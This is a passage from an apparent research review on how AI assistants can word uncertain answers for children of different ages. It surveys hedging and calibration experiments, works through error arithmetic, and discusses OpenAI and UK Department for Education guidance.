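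The researchers then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each confidence level, which left about 12,800 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, such as those who gave 100 to a sentence that refused to answer. But the filter must also have removed ratings from careful people who read "I'm fairly sure" differently from most.

Tao and colleagues trained a small model to predict the average rating of any hedged sentence. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, roughly half that of GPT-5. They tested it only on sentences with at least three ratings left after exclusions, so this is the error in predicting the consensus of the remaining raters, and the error for any one adult would probably be larger. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the event is common than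 when it is rare, which a single number per phrase can't capture.

If adults' ratings determine the probability assigned to each phrasing, the same answers can be well calibrated for adults and badly calibrated for children. For example, an assistant might give 50 plain answers, 95% of them right, and 50 answers with "probably", 70% of them right. An adult who reads the two forms as 95% and 70% has a calibration error of zero. A child who reads both as 95% is overconfident by 25 percentage points on half the answers, which gives a calibration error of 0.125. Her AUROC is 0.5 because she has the same confidence in every answer.

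Retraining the model to fix this would require data on how children interpret these phrases, rather than adult ratings. A scale from 0 to 100 makes little sense to a six-year-old. The accept-or-reject listener that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used would be easier to adapt, because even a young child can say whether she believes an answer. Researchers would need many such judgements from children at each age, and a listener model that imitated adults could not replace them.

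An accurate confidence score is useful even if a child can only tell hedged answers from plain ones, because the developer can use it to decide which answers to hedge, for example all those below 80%. The child never has to see the score. The developer has to choose the cut-off, and a higher one would add hedges to more wrong answers but also to more right ones.

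## Whether listeners act on a model's stated confidence

Adults believe an AI's answer less when it hedges, but their own answers don't always improve. Hedging seems to help most when the AI hedges on its wrong answers and the listener has another way to find the right one. Almost all of this evidence comes from adults, and much of it from old models, so applying it to children takes some guesswork.

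Better calibration doesn't guarantee that listeners will use better judgement. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring how well a model's confidence fits the quality of its answers often isn't enough to understand the risk of overreliance. Asking people whether they trust the model isn't enough either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. For example, a child can call an assistant unreliable and still copy its answer into her homework.

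### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches readers. Each of 301 American adults received 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. Readers saw the model's explanation but not its internal probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

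The first 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had fairly good information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers, who also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

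The other 179 people read explanations containing "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer. They were most confident in the long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and least confident in a bare nine-word statement of the answer. The extra words didn't help them spot mistakes (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). Children also judge how much speakers know by how much they say, so a long hedged answer could sound surer to a child than a short one.

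Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two happened to match, so nobody used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. In those judgements, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. The questions were hard, and the readers knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. A nine-year-old who doubts the answer "Saturn" has the same problem if she can't think of a better one and doesn't look it up.

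### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues found a gain in accuracy. In their experiment, 404 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, four right and four wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a hedge like "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

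| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

The "I'm not sure" group agreed with the AI less often than the plain group and got more questions right, and both differences were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, which suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

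*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises this experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but that doesn't match the results Kim and colleagues report. The summary would fit a narrower comparison within the "I'm not sure" group, where people did about equally well on hedged questions (76%) and unhedged ones (74%).

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group got about 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the plain group. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hedges made people warier of the whole system.

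General wariness is useful when a system is wrong half the time, but it would be much less useful with an assistant that is usually right, because a child would spend most of her effort doubting good answers. In this experiment, the people with no AI did best.

The yes-or-no format also helped. Anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with the right answer, whereas a child who rejects "Saturn" still has several planets to choose from. This may partly explain why accuracy rose here but not in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. People could also search for the answer, and those in the "I'm not sure" group reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

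People who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system than the plain group (2.9 compared with 3.3 on a five-point scale), and one called it "very non-committal". But they rated it about as trustworthy. If children react the same way, some could stop using an assistant that hedges even though they still trust it.

### When hedges land on the wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, is the most direct test of where the hedges should go. In the study, 210 British adults read recorded exchanges in which a person described puzzle pieces and an AI, GPT-4.1, picked them out. For each move, the participants said whether they would accept it or do something else, such as ask the AI to explain. The AI had chosen the intended piece only 36% of the time, and most participants couldn't see the board.

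| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions helped people tell right moves from wrong ones, because they could compare the description with the piece they wanted. Hedging on about half of the wrong moves helped further, making people about as good at spotting errors as a group who could see the board.

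But to place those hedges, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong, and a real assistant doesn't know that. When they placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a sign that the move was safe.

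These last comparisons are only descriptive, and the model's uncertainty was an especially poor guide on the moves in this study. A better-calibrated model would place its hedges better. But people used the same words well in one hedged version and badly in the other, so a developer can't judge a hedge by testing its wording alone.

### Medium levels of doubt

Hedging doesn't always lower trust. Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the AI expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not its advice was accurate.

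If medium hedging raises trust in bad advice as well as good, it makes the assistant sound pleasant without warning children that the advice may be wrong. Codenames also rewards plausible guesses, so a tentative suggestion suits the game better than it suits a question about Saturn. The findings therefore don't show that a children's assistant should always sound moderately unsure.

Experiments also define "medium" confidence differently. Steyvers and colleagues used "somewhat sure" for their middle level, and readers trusted those answers less than answers marked "sure". Both results could be right, since a moderate hedge can make people believe a single answer less while making the speaker seem more sensible overall.

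### Learners with a faulty chatbot

The experiments described so far involved short tasks with little to learn. The constantly hedging chatbot tested by Li and colleagues was meant to teach. It made users less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Its users were almost certainly adults. Tiffany Li, the lead researcher, wrote her doctoral dissertation on the same line of work, and *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes that work as research on adult learners.

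Learners could avoid the chatbot's mistakes by using it less, but they also missed what its correct answers could have taught them. Shorter answers didn't lead people to use other resources more.

An earlier experiment shows how hard it is to catch a chatbot's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how learners cope with factual errors that the researchers had planted in a chatbot's answers. The participants were 177 college students and adult learners studying introductory statistics, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They had an online textbook and a search engine, and they could earn a small bonus for reporting problems.

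Learners whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. On the practice problems affected by errors, they averaged between 25% and 30%, compared with between 60% and 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some learners checked only the answers that conflicted with what they already knew. That is a poor strategy for beginners, and children are beginners in most subjects they ask about.

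A good hedge might have shown these learners where to look, but they would still have needed to find the right answer and understand it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that pointed out doubtful parts of a long answer, explained the doubt and suggested what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler display of confidence cues, and they checked answers more efficiently with the tool. The sample is small, but the result fits the general pattern that people find it easier to notice doubt than to resolve it.

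### Learning what an assistant's confidence means

People may be able to adjust to a badly calibrated assistant after using it for a while. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 adults. On each of 50 trials, an AI answered which colour of moving dots was more common and gave its confidence as a percentage. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

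| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1 to 10 | Correct judgements, trials 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it.

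Li and Steyvers explain this with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the listener believes that it is right with probability v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the listener's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to stated confidence. A listener with b = 0 and w = 1 believes the stated number, while one with w = 0 ignores it. The average starting values were about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a listener would interpret "50%" as about 65%, "90%" as about 89% and "10%" as about 29%. She therefore trusts low-confidence answers too much.

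After each answer, she compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both b and w then change in proportion to the difference. If she thought an answer had an 89% chance of being right and it was wrong, the difference is −0.89, and her baseline trust falls a lot. If she had given it a 29% chance, the difference would be −0.29, and her baseline trust would fall much less.

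This learning depends on finding out whether each answer was right. The adults got that feedback 50 times in about nine minutes, whereas a child may notice an assistant's mistake once every few weeks. The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, since an ideal listener could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly. A real assistant would give children weaker signals, usually in words.

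Still, the experiment suggests that listeners, like developers, can correct for an assistant that always sounds a bit too confident, as long as it sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right.

### A hundred answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 of a child's questions. It states 80 answers flatly, and 95% of them are right. It hedges the other 20, and half of those are right. So 4 of the flat answers and 10 of the hedged ones are wrong, for a total of 14.

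A child who checks every hedged answer and always finds the right one ends up with 4 errors, while a child who ignores the hedges ends up with 14, as many as if the assistant had never hedged. A third child decides that the hedging assistant isn't very clever, switches to a source that always sounds confident but is right only 75% of the time, and ends up with 25 errors.

Perfect checking is unrealistic. If the child corrects only a share s of the wrong hedged answers, and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, she ends up with 4 + 10(1 − s) errors. That is 9 errors if s is 50% and 12.5 if s is 15%, which is hardly better than the 14 she would have if she ignored the hedges. The 15% comes from the statistics learners, whose chatbot gave no hint about where its planted errors were, so a child who sees well-placed hedges might correct more.

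Hedges seem to prompt some checking. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that people looked at the source for 70% of answers with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers without it. But they tested only six adults, so this hardly counts as evidence on its own.

For a group of children, the average number of errors depends on how many check and how many leave. If a share k of them check, with success rate s, and a share a leave for the worse source, the average is:

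14 − 10ks + 11a

If 30% of children check, half of their checks succeed and 10% leave, the average is 13.6 errors, compared with 14 for the unhedged assistant. In this example, hedging barely helps, and it would be harmful if a few more children left.

A child could also keep the assistant's 80 flat answers and ask the other source only about the 20 hedged ones. If that source is right 75% of the time on those questions, she ends up with 9 errors, 4 from the flat answers and 5 from the other source, which is fewer than if she had ignored the hedges. The other source would probably do worse on hard questions, but she still gains as long as it gets more than half of them right. Turning to a less accurate source can therefore make sense for a single hedged answer, even though it is a bad idea for all 100.

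### Which children might behave in each way

No study has followed children through choices like these. The matches in this table are inferences from experiments that measured something else.

| Listener | Errors left | Children who might do this | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks hedged answers successfully | 4 | Some teenagers, perhaps some children from about ten | Most ten-year-olds accept that an expert may not know something, and some high schoolers valued chatbots that admit their limits |
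| Ignores hedges | 14 | Many children of about seven to ten, and some younger ones | Trust in technology seems to peak at these ages, and most four- to seven-year-olds followed a robot that said "I think" |
| Asks another source about hedged answers only | 9 | Four- and five-year-olds with someone else to ask | They mostly treat confidence as information about the current answer |
| Leaves for a confident but worse source | 25 | Some six- to eight-year-olds with another source at hand | They expect a confident speaker to know more, and they gave no credit for justified hesitancy |

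The top row is probably the most optimistic. A ten-year-old may accept that experts have limits and still not stop to look something up, or she may look it up and not find the right answer. The college students and adults in the statistics experiment had a textbook open and still missed most errors.

In the last row, the child has to draw a conclusion about the assistant as a whole. This is a bigger concern with six- to eight-year-olds than with preschoolers, who seem less likely to generalise from confidence. But a child who expects a confident woman to label pictures correctly won't necessarily stop using a familiar assistant because it hedges one answer in five.

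The table also leaves out children who drop a hedged answer and don't look for another. A four-year-old who doesn't learn a word from an unsure adult does something similar. A child who dropped every hedged answer would be left with 4 wrong answers out of 100, the same as the perfect checker, but would also lose 10 right ones.

*Sense and Sensibility* (2025) examined whether a social robot's apparent certainty affected whether high-school students went along with it. The robot argued for right or wrong answers to true-or-false questions while appearing uncertain, neutral or certain. This is much closer to the situation of a teenager using an AI assistant than the puppet and video experiments are. But the robot showed its certainty through its words, voice and face together, so developers can't infer from the study how much a typed "I'm not sure" would influence teenagers.

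### Does better calibration help children anyway?

Children can arguably benefit from hedges without understanding them. In the 100-answer example, an assistant that never hedges makes 14 confident errors, while the hedging one makes 4. A confident error may do more harm than a hedged one. Four-year-olds gave up a guess more readily than a confident claim when the evidence was mixed. An adult reading the answer with a child can also act on a hedge that the child misses.

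Training a model to state its confidence accurately adds hedges to some of its wrong answers but doesn't by itself correct them, so a child who ignores hedges still believes all 14 wrong answers.

Calibration is more likely to help these children if the assistant uses its confidence before it answers. A developer could have it search for a source or try the question again whenever its confidence is low. If this corrected half of the 10 wrong hedged answers, the child who ignores hedges would have 9 errors instead of 14. She would benefit without having to notice or understand the hedges, but how much would depend on how reliably low confidence identifies the model's mistakes.

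The opposing argument is that hedging will drive children to worse sources. Each step is plausible: young children prefer confident speakers, they can't spot most mistakes, and they can always find another website or chatbot that sounds certain. Adults in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were also less willing to use a system that repeatedly expressed uncertainty.

That system hedged half of its answers, though, and the chatbot in the learning study hedged all of them. The assistant in the example hedges only one answer in five, and a better model would need to hedge even less. A child alone with an assistant also has no confident speaker to compare it with, and switching to another source takes some effort.

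The harm also depends on how accurate the other source is. A child who switches to an equally accurate assistant that never hedges will have 14 errors, the same number as if she had stayed and ignored the hedges, though she will no longer get the warnings. The figure of 25 comes entirely from assuming that the confident source is much less accurate, which may be true of a random video or a friend but needn't be true of another current AI model.

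So the case against hedging is strongest for children of about six to eight who can easily turn to a worse source. Developers have good reason to resolve as much doubt as possible before showing these children an answer, and to hedge only when the answer is still likely to be wrong. The case is weakest for preschoolers, who seem to judge one answer at a time, and for older children who know what to do with a doubtful answer.

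## Wording an uncertain answer for children of different ages

In a good uncertain answer for a child, the assistant states plainly what it knows, puts the doubt in its own short sentence, explains why it is unsure and suggests one thing to do next. Experiments with children support some of this advice, and the rest is based on experiments with adults or on inference.

### Answering, hedging or declining

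The first decision is whether to give an answer at all. OpenAI (2025) has a general rule for this in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. Doubt matters more when there is a lot of it and when a mistake could do harm. The Model Spec ranks the possible results from best to worst:

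1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking assumes a listener who understands hedges. To see what changes with a child who doesn't, suppose the five results are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. These numbers are invented, but they keep OpenAI's order. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average scores are:

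- **Stated flatly:** p − 2(1 − p)
- **Hedged:** 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p)
- **No answer:** 0

If the listener understands hedges, the assistant should answer without hedging when its answer is more than 88% likely to be correct, hedge when the probability is between 38% and 88%, and decline to answer when it is lower.

A child who ignores hedges treats an uncertain answer as certain, so any answer with less than a 67% chance of being right does her more harm than good on average. A child who disregards every hedged answer gains nothing from one, so hedging has the same effect on her as declining to answer. A hedged guess with a 50% chance of being right is worth offering to an adult, but it harms the first child on average and doesn't help the second. With young children, the assistant should look for a better answer in such cases, or decline.

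The cut-off also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a confident wrong answer loses 19 points instead of 2, a flat answer is worth giving only when the assistant is more than 95% sure. A five-year-old who asks whether she can eat a berry should hear "Don't eat it. Show it to a grown-up," even if the assistant has a good guess about which berry it is.

### Choosing how to show the doubt

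If the assistant does answer, its designer can choose among several ways to show doubt. In the table, the child has asked how many moons Saturn has.

| Option | Example | Evidence from children | What a designer must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hedge | "I think it has 274." | Three-year-olds were less willing to believe an unlikely name after "I think" | That a hedge also works on a fact the child can't judge |
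| Known and unknown parts | "It has more than any other planet. I don't know exactly how many." | Four- and five-year-olds judged confidence one answer at a time | That they can separate two claims in one reply |
| Reason for doubt | "Nobody can count them all." | Most children of about ten preferred this to an impossible number | How much the reason adds to "I don't know" |
| Named source | "NASA's list says 274." | Some students who built chatbots said that sources made them more trustworthy | That children will open the source and understand it |
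| Invitation to check | "You could ask your teacher." | Children struggled to reword questions that a voice assistant didn't understand | That a specific suggestion would help |
| Percentage | "I'm 70% sure." | Not tested in the experiments above | That the child can apply a percentage to a single answer |
| Confidence bar | A bar filled to 70 out of 100 | Middle and high schoolers saw one while building chatbots | That it changes which answers they believe |

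A hedge with no explanation is short and easy to say aloud, but the child can't learn from it what is uncertain or how to respond.

#### Which claim is in doubt

Most answers contain more than one claim. "I think Saturn has the most moons, with 274" might mean the assistant doubts the planet, the number or both. If a young child rejects the whole sentence when only the number is in doubt, she also rejects the true claim that Saturn has the most moons.

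OpenAI allows a qualifier either next to the doubtful part of an answer or at the end. Putting it next to the doubtful part is probably better for children, because a child may stop reading before the end, and "I'm not sure about this" after three sentences doesn't show which sentence it refers to.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid a hedge by making a less precise claim. An assistant that doubts Saturn has exactly 274 moons may still be certain that the planet has more than 200. OpenAI recommends round numbers, ranges and words like "about" for uncertain quantities. Its example of a bad answer states that exactly 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, when estimates only support "over 100" or "100-150". Less precise claims suit young children particularly well, because they can take them at face value without being misled.

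#### Giving a reason

A reason can tell the child whether to keep looking. OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, and each one calls for a different next step:

| Why the assistant is unsure | Wording for a child | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | "I don't know much about this beetle." | Look in a book about beetles |
| Its information may be old | "People may have found more moons since I learned about them." | Find a newer web page |
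| The question is unclear | "Do you mean Mercury the planet or mercury the metal?" | Explain what she meant |
| Nobody can know | "Nobody can count every leaf." | Stop looking, or make an estimate |
| It hasn't happened yet | "Nobody knows who will win." | Wait and see |

These wordings are suggestions, but each tells the child more than the bare "I don't know" of older voice assistants.

Giving a reason for the uncertainty also has risks. The model's reason may have little to do with why its answer is doubtful. A long explanation can make the answer seem more certain than it is, so one short reason is safer than a paragraph.

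Asking the child a clarifying question can also do harm. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 adults an AI's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds. The AI first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a point the AI had asked about. A child who has just explained which Mercury she meant might assume that the answer must now be right.

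#### Naming a source

A source gives the child a place to check the answer. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. One high schooler told Ozturk and colleagues that a physics chatbot would be more trustworthy if it used real textbooks.

But a source helps only if somebody reads it. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 adults each saw one answer that contradicted its supporting source, and only one identified the error. If adults miss such errors, a nine-year-old probably will too, and the name "NASA" may make the answer sound more official. The assistant should tell the child what to look for, as in "Look for the number of confirmed moons on NASA's Saturn page."

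#### Suggesting what to do next

"Ask your teacher" is easy to understand and brings in someone who can explain the answer. It also works when the child can't read the source herself. But a child usually can't reach a teacher at nine in the evening, and a parent may be a less reliable source on Saturn's moons than the assistant. A designer should choose a check that the child can carry out.

The suggestion also stops signaling doubt if it follows every answer. The AI could ask an older child a question instead, such as "Does this match what your textbook says?" Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them notice flawed claims. Such questions come after the answer, unlike the ones that made adults less careful in the team's own experiment.

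#### Percentages and confidence bars

A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but most children under about ten haven't learned the mathematics needed to understand percentages. OpenAI's rule is to avoid them unless the user or developer asks for them. That seems right for children too, though a fifteen-year-old who asks "How sure are you?" could reasonably get a percentage.

A confidence bar shows uncertainty separately from the wording of the answer. Ozturk and colleagues included one in their chatbot-building software so that students might notice when a chatbot sounded more confident than the model was. But the model's confidence may be badly calibrated, and a child could mistake a nearly full bar for a good mark. A voice assistant without a screen can't show a bar.

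For younger children, Ozturk and colleagues suggest a light that turns green when a chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy and red when it didn't. This could work in a lesson where the teacher already knows the answers, but it can't work for a new question, because the software would need to know whether the answer was right. The colours could also mislead, since a hedged wrong answer might get a green light for good calibration, and many children would take green to mean "correct".

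### One question at three ages

Suppose a child asks, "Which planet has the most moons, and how many does it have?" The assistant can answer "Saturn" with near certainty. Its count of 274 dates from March 2025, when astronomers added 128 moons to the list, and it can't search the web for a newer one.

To a five-year-old, a voice assistant could say: "Saturn has the most moons. It has more than two hundred! Nobody knows exactly how many, because people keep finding new ones."

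The assistant says "Saturn" without a hedge because it is sure of it, and because four-year-olds tend not to learn a new word from an adult who sounds unsure. The number comes before the part about what nobody knows because five- and six-year-olds usually prefer an expert who gives a number to one who says "I don't know". The last sentence may not mean much to a child this young, but if she misses it, she still learns two true facts.

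For a nine-year-old, a chatbot could write: "Saturn has the most moons. It has more than 270, but I don't know the exact number today because astronomers keep finding new ones. You can look up the latest count on NASA's Saturn page."

This version uses "I don't know" rather than "I think" or "I guess", which children don't reliably distinguish until about eight. It includes a reason because, in experiments where an expert always gave a reason for not knowing, children's acceptance of the expert's ignorance rose between the ages of about eight and ten. It includes a specific next step because children who got no useful reply from a voice assistant often repeated the question more loudly.

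An AI could tell a fifteen-year-old, "Saturn has by far the most moons. The latest count I have is 274, from March 2025, but it may be out of date because astronomers added 128 moons that month. You can check NASA's current list if you need the exact number."

The exact figure is useful here because the date next to it helps the reader judge how far to rely on it. High schoolers also made chatbots that were more open about their own limits than the ones younger students made. The reply is short because long explanations made adults overconfident, and a teenager loses little with a shorter answer.

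All three replies express confidence about Saturn and the same amount of doubt about the exact count. Only the vocabulary, the precision of the number and the suggested next step change with the child's age.

### How the wording goes wrong

#### Hedging everything

ChatGPT already displays a permanent reminder to check important facts. Adding "but you may want to verify this" to every reply only repeats that reminder, without showing users which answers to check.

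In March 2026, an update to one of ChatGPT's models reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Removing caveats from answers that are almost certainly right would make the remaining caveats more informative, but removing them from doubtful answers would make the rest less informative. A developer therefore has to check which answers lost their caveats.

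#### Polite wording that sounds like doubt

A tutor that is certain line 3 contains a mistake might still write, "I think you might want to look at line 3 again." A nine-year-old may take the tact for doubt and conclude that line 3 is probably fine.

One middle schooler told Ozturk and colleagues that a chatbot with high assertiveness and formality could seem rude, and therefore not trustworthy. The tutor can avoid being blunt and still keep "I think" and "might" for real doubt by putting the kindness in one sentence and the correction in another: "Your first two lines are right. Line 3 has a mistake, because 7 × 8 is 56."

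#### A cheerful voice reading an uncertain sentence

A synthetic voice can read "It might be Saturn" in the same bright tone as "It's Saturn!", which could weaken the hedge for a child who notices pitch. The elementary pupils in the chatbot-building study could set the speed, volume and pitch of their talking toy's voice, but not separately for doubtful answers.

More natural speech doesn't automatically solve this. In June 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice more realistic pauses and emphasis, but warned that the update could cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch. A child might hear an accidental rise in pitch as doubt, or miss real doubt because the voice sounds fluent.

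The tone of a spoken AI answer does not yet reliably reflect the model's confidence, so the words have to express any uncertainty. A separate sentence such as "I'm not sure about the number" is harder to miss than "probably" in the middle of a sentence. A neutral tone would at least not contradict the stated uncertainty.

#### Simplification that deletes the qualifier

Short sentences help children, but a model can easily drop small words like "may" when it shortens a text. For example, it might shorten "Scientists think *T. rex* may have used its small arms to hold prey" to "*T. rex* used its small arms to hold its food," which is easier to read but presents a hypothesis as fact.

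The instructions that developers give a model can make this more likely. Vahedian Movahed and Martin told their model that it was an expert on the chosen topic and was talking to a student of a certain age. The rest of the prompt dealt with staying on topic and didn't mention uncertainty. The chatbot still gave some approximate answers. When a seventh-grader asked about the price of Jordan trainers, it gave a typical range and said that one model cost "about 190 dollars". These two answers don't show how often it would keep qualifiers in a harder subject.

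A developer can check whether a simplified answer has lost the original's uncertainty by listing the doubtful claims in the full answer and looking for each one in the simplified version. Each claim should keep its qualifier, be replaced by a weaker statement that is certainly true, or be left out. If the simplified version keeps the claim and drops only the word "may", the simplification has failed.

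### Should the youngest children get plain answers?

Some evidence supports giving children under about six plain, confident answers, because a hedge at that age may keep a child from learning a true fact and bring her little benefit.

Young children are the least able to detect a mistake, so they are particularly unlikely to notice when a confident answer is wrong. They can hardly learn what "might" means if the adults and machines around them don't use it. And since preschoolers mostly judge one answer at a time, hedging an uncertain answer probably won't damage their trust.

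Hiding doubt also conflicts with honesty. OpenAI's rules forbid even "white lies" told to make a user feel better. An AI comes close to telling one if it is unsure but says "It's definitely 274" to a child because certainty is easier to understand.

An assistant can be both plain and honest with a young child by making a simpler claim that is true, such as "Saturn has more than two hundred moons" instead of an exact count. If no such claim is available, it can decline to answer or say one clear "I'm not sure". It shouldn't present a doubtful answer to a young child as fact.

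### Should an assistant guess the child's age?

The case for adapting wording to age is strong in principle, since a sentence that suits a fifteen-year-old may be useless to a five-year-old. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company already gives a teen version automatically to people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds that when the system isn't confident about someone's age, it uses the under-18 version and gives adults a way to prove their age.

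This system wasn't designed to choose hedges. It divides users at 18, while most of the known changes in how children interpret confidence happen between about four and ten. It may also classify a nine-year-old as an adult if she uses her mother's account or a shared family tablet.

Age is a rough guide even when the assistant knows it, because children of the same age differ widely in how they respond to hedges. Asking children their age may not give a precise answer either. The chatbot built by Vahedian Movahed and Martin had children pick an age range from 7–9, 9–11 or 12–14, so a nine-year-old could have chosen either of the first two.

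Using one style for everyone avoids these errors and is easier to check. For example, "I know this part, but I don't know that part, because..." is clear to most nine-year-olds and doesn't insult an adult. But it is probably too long for a five-year-old, and a teenager may want more detail.

The harm from wrongly guessing a user's age depends on what the assistant changes in its answer. If it only uses simpler words or suggests asking a parent, an adult mistaken for a child loses little. If it also hides doubts from people it takes for children, a wrong guess could leave an adult with a false sense of certainty. An estimated age should affect the vocabulary and the suggested next step, but not whether the assistant admits a doubt. A product made for five-year-olds has better information about its users' ages and can also reasonably decline to answer more often.

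### What OpenAI and the UK government tell developers

OpenAI's uncertainty rule applies to users in general. It suggests that a model say "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a likely guess, and "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it doesn't. The rule is a guideline, the lowest of five levels of authority in the Model Spec, so a company that builds a children's app on an OpenAI model can choose a different style.

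In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. The announcement lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, deal with teenagers by "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", and set clear expectations. It doesn't mention how to state uncertainty, but the commitments have some bearing on wording. Suggesting that a teenager ask a teacher fits the commitment to offline support, and a fifteen-year-old might well find "Nobody knows, so let's ask a grown-up!" condescending.

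The launch announcement for ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 doesn't discuss hedging or stated confidence either. It describes guiding questions, quizzes and reminders for students who seem to want a homework shortcut. OpenAI also began publishing evaluations of how its models treat under-18s, covering areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. The same day, it added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which it lists separately from the changes for teenagers.

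The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, tells developers not to make products seem like people. Products should avoid "I-statements", including the hedge "I think". The only exception is role-play that serves a teaching purpose, has a time limit and is clearly marked as role-play.

The rule is about emotional and social development, but it also removes the most common English hedge, along with "I'm not sure" and probably "I don't know". In the experiment with medical questions, "I'm not sure, but..." helped adults more clearly than the impersonal "It's not clear, but...". A developer who follows the English standards may therefore lose some of a hedge's effect, though children may not show the same difference.

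"It might be Saturn" follows the rule and has better support from research on children. Five-year-olds recognise that "might" is weaker than "is", and by age seven, children make almost no mistakes with "might" and "will". For the worked example, a school chatbot could write, "Saturn has more than 270 moons. The exact number may have changed, because astronomers keep finding new ones."

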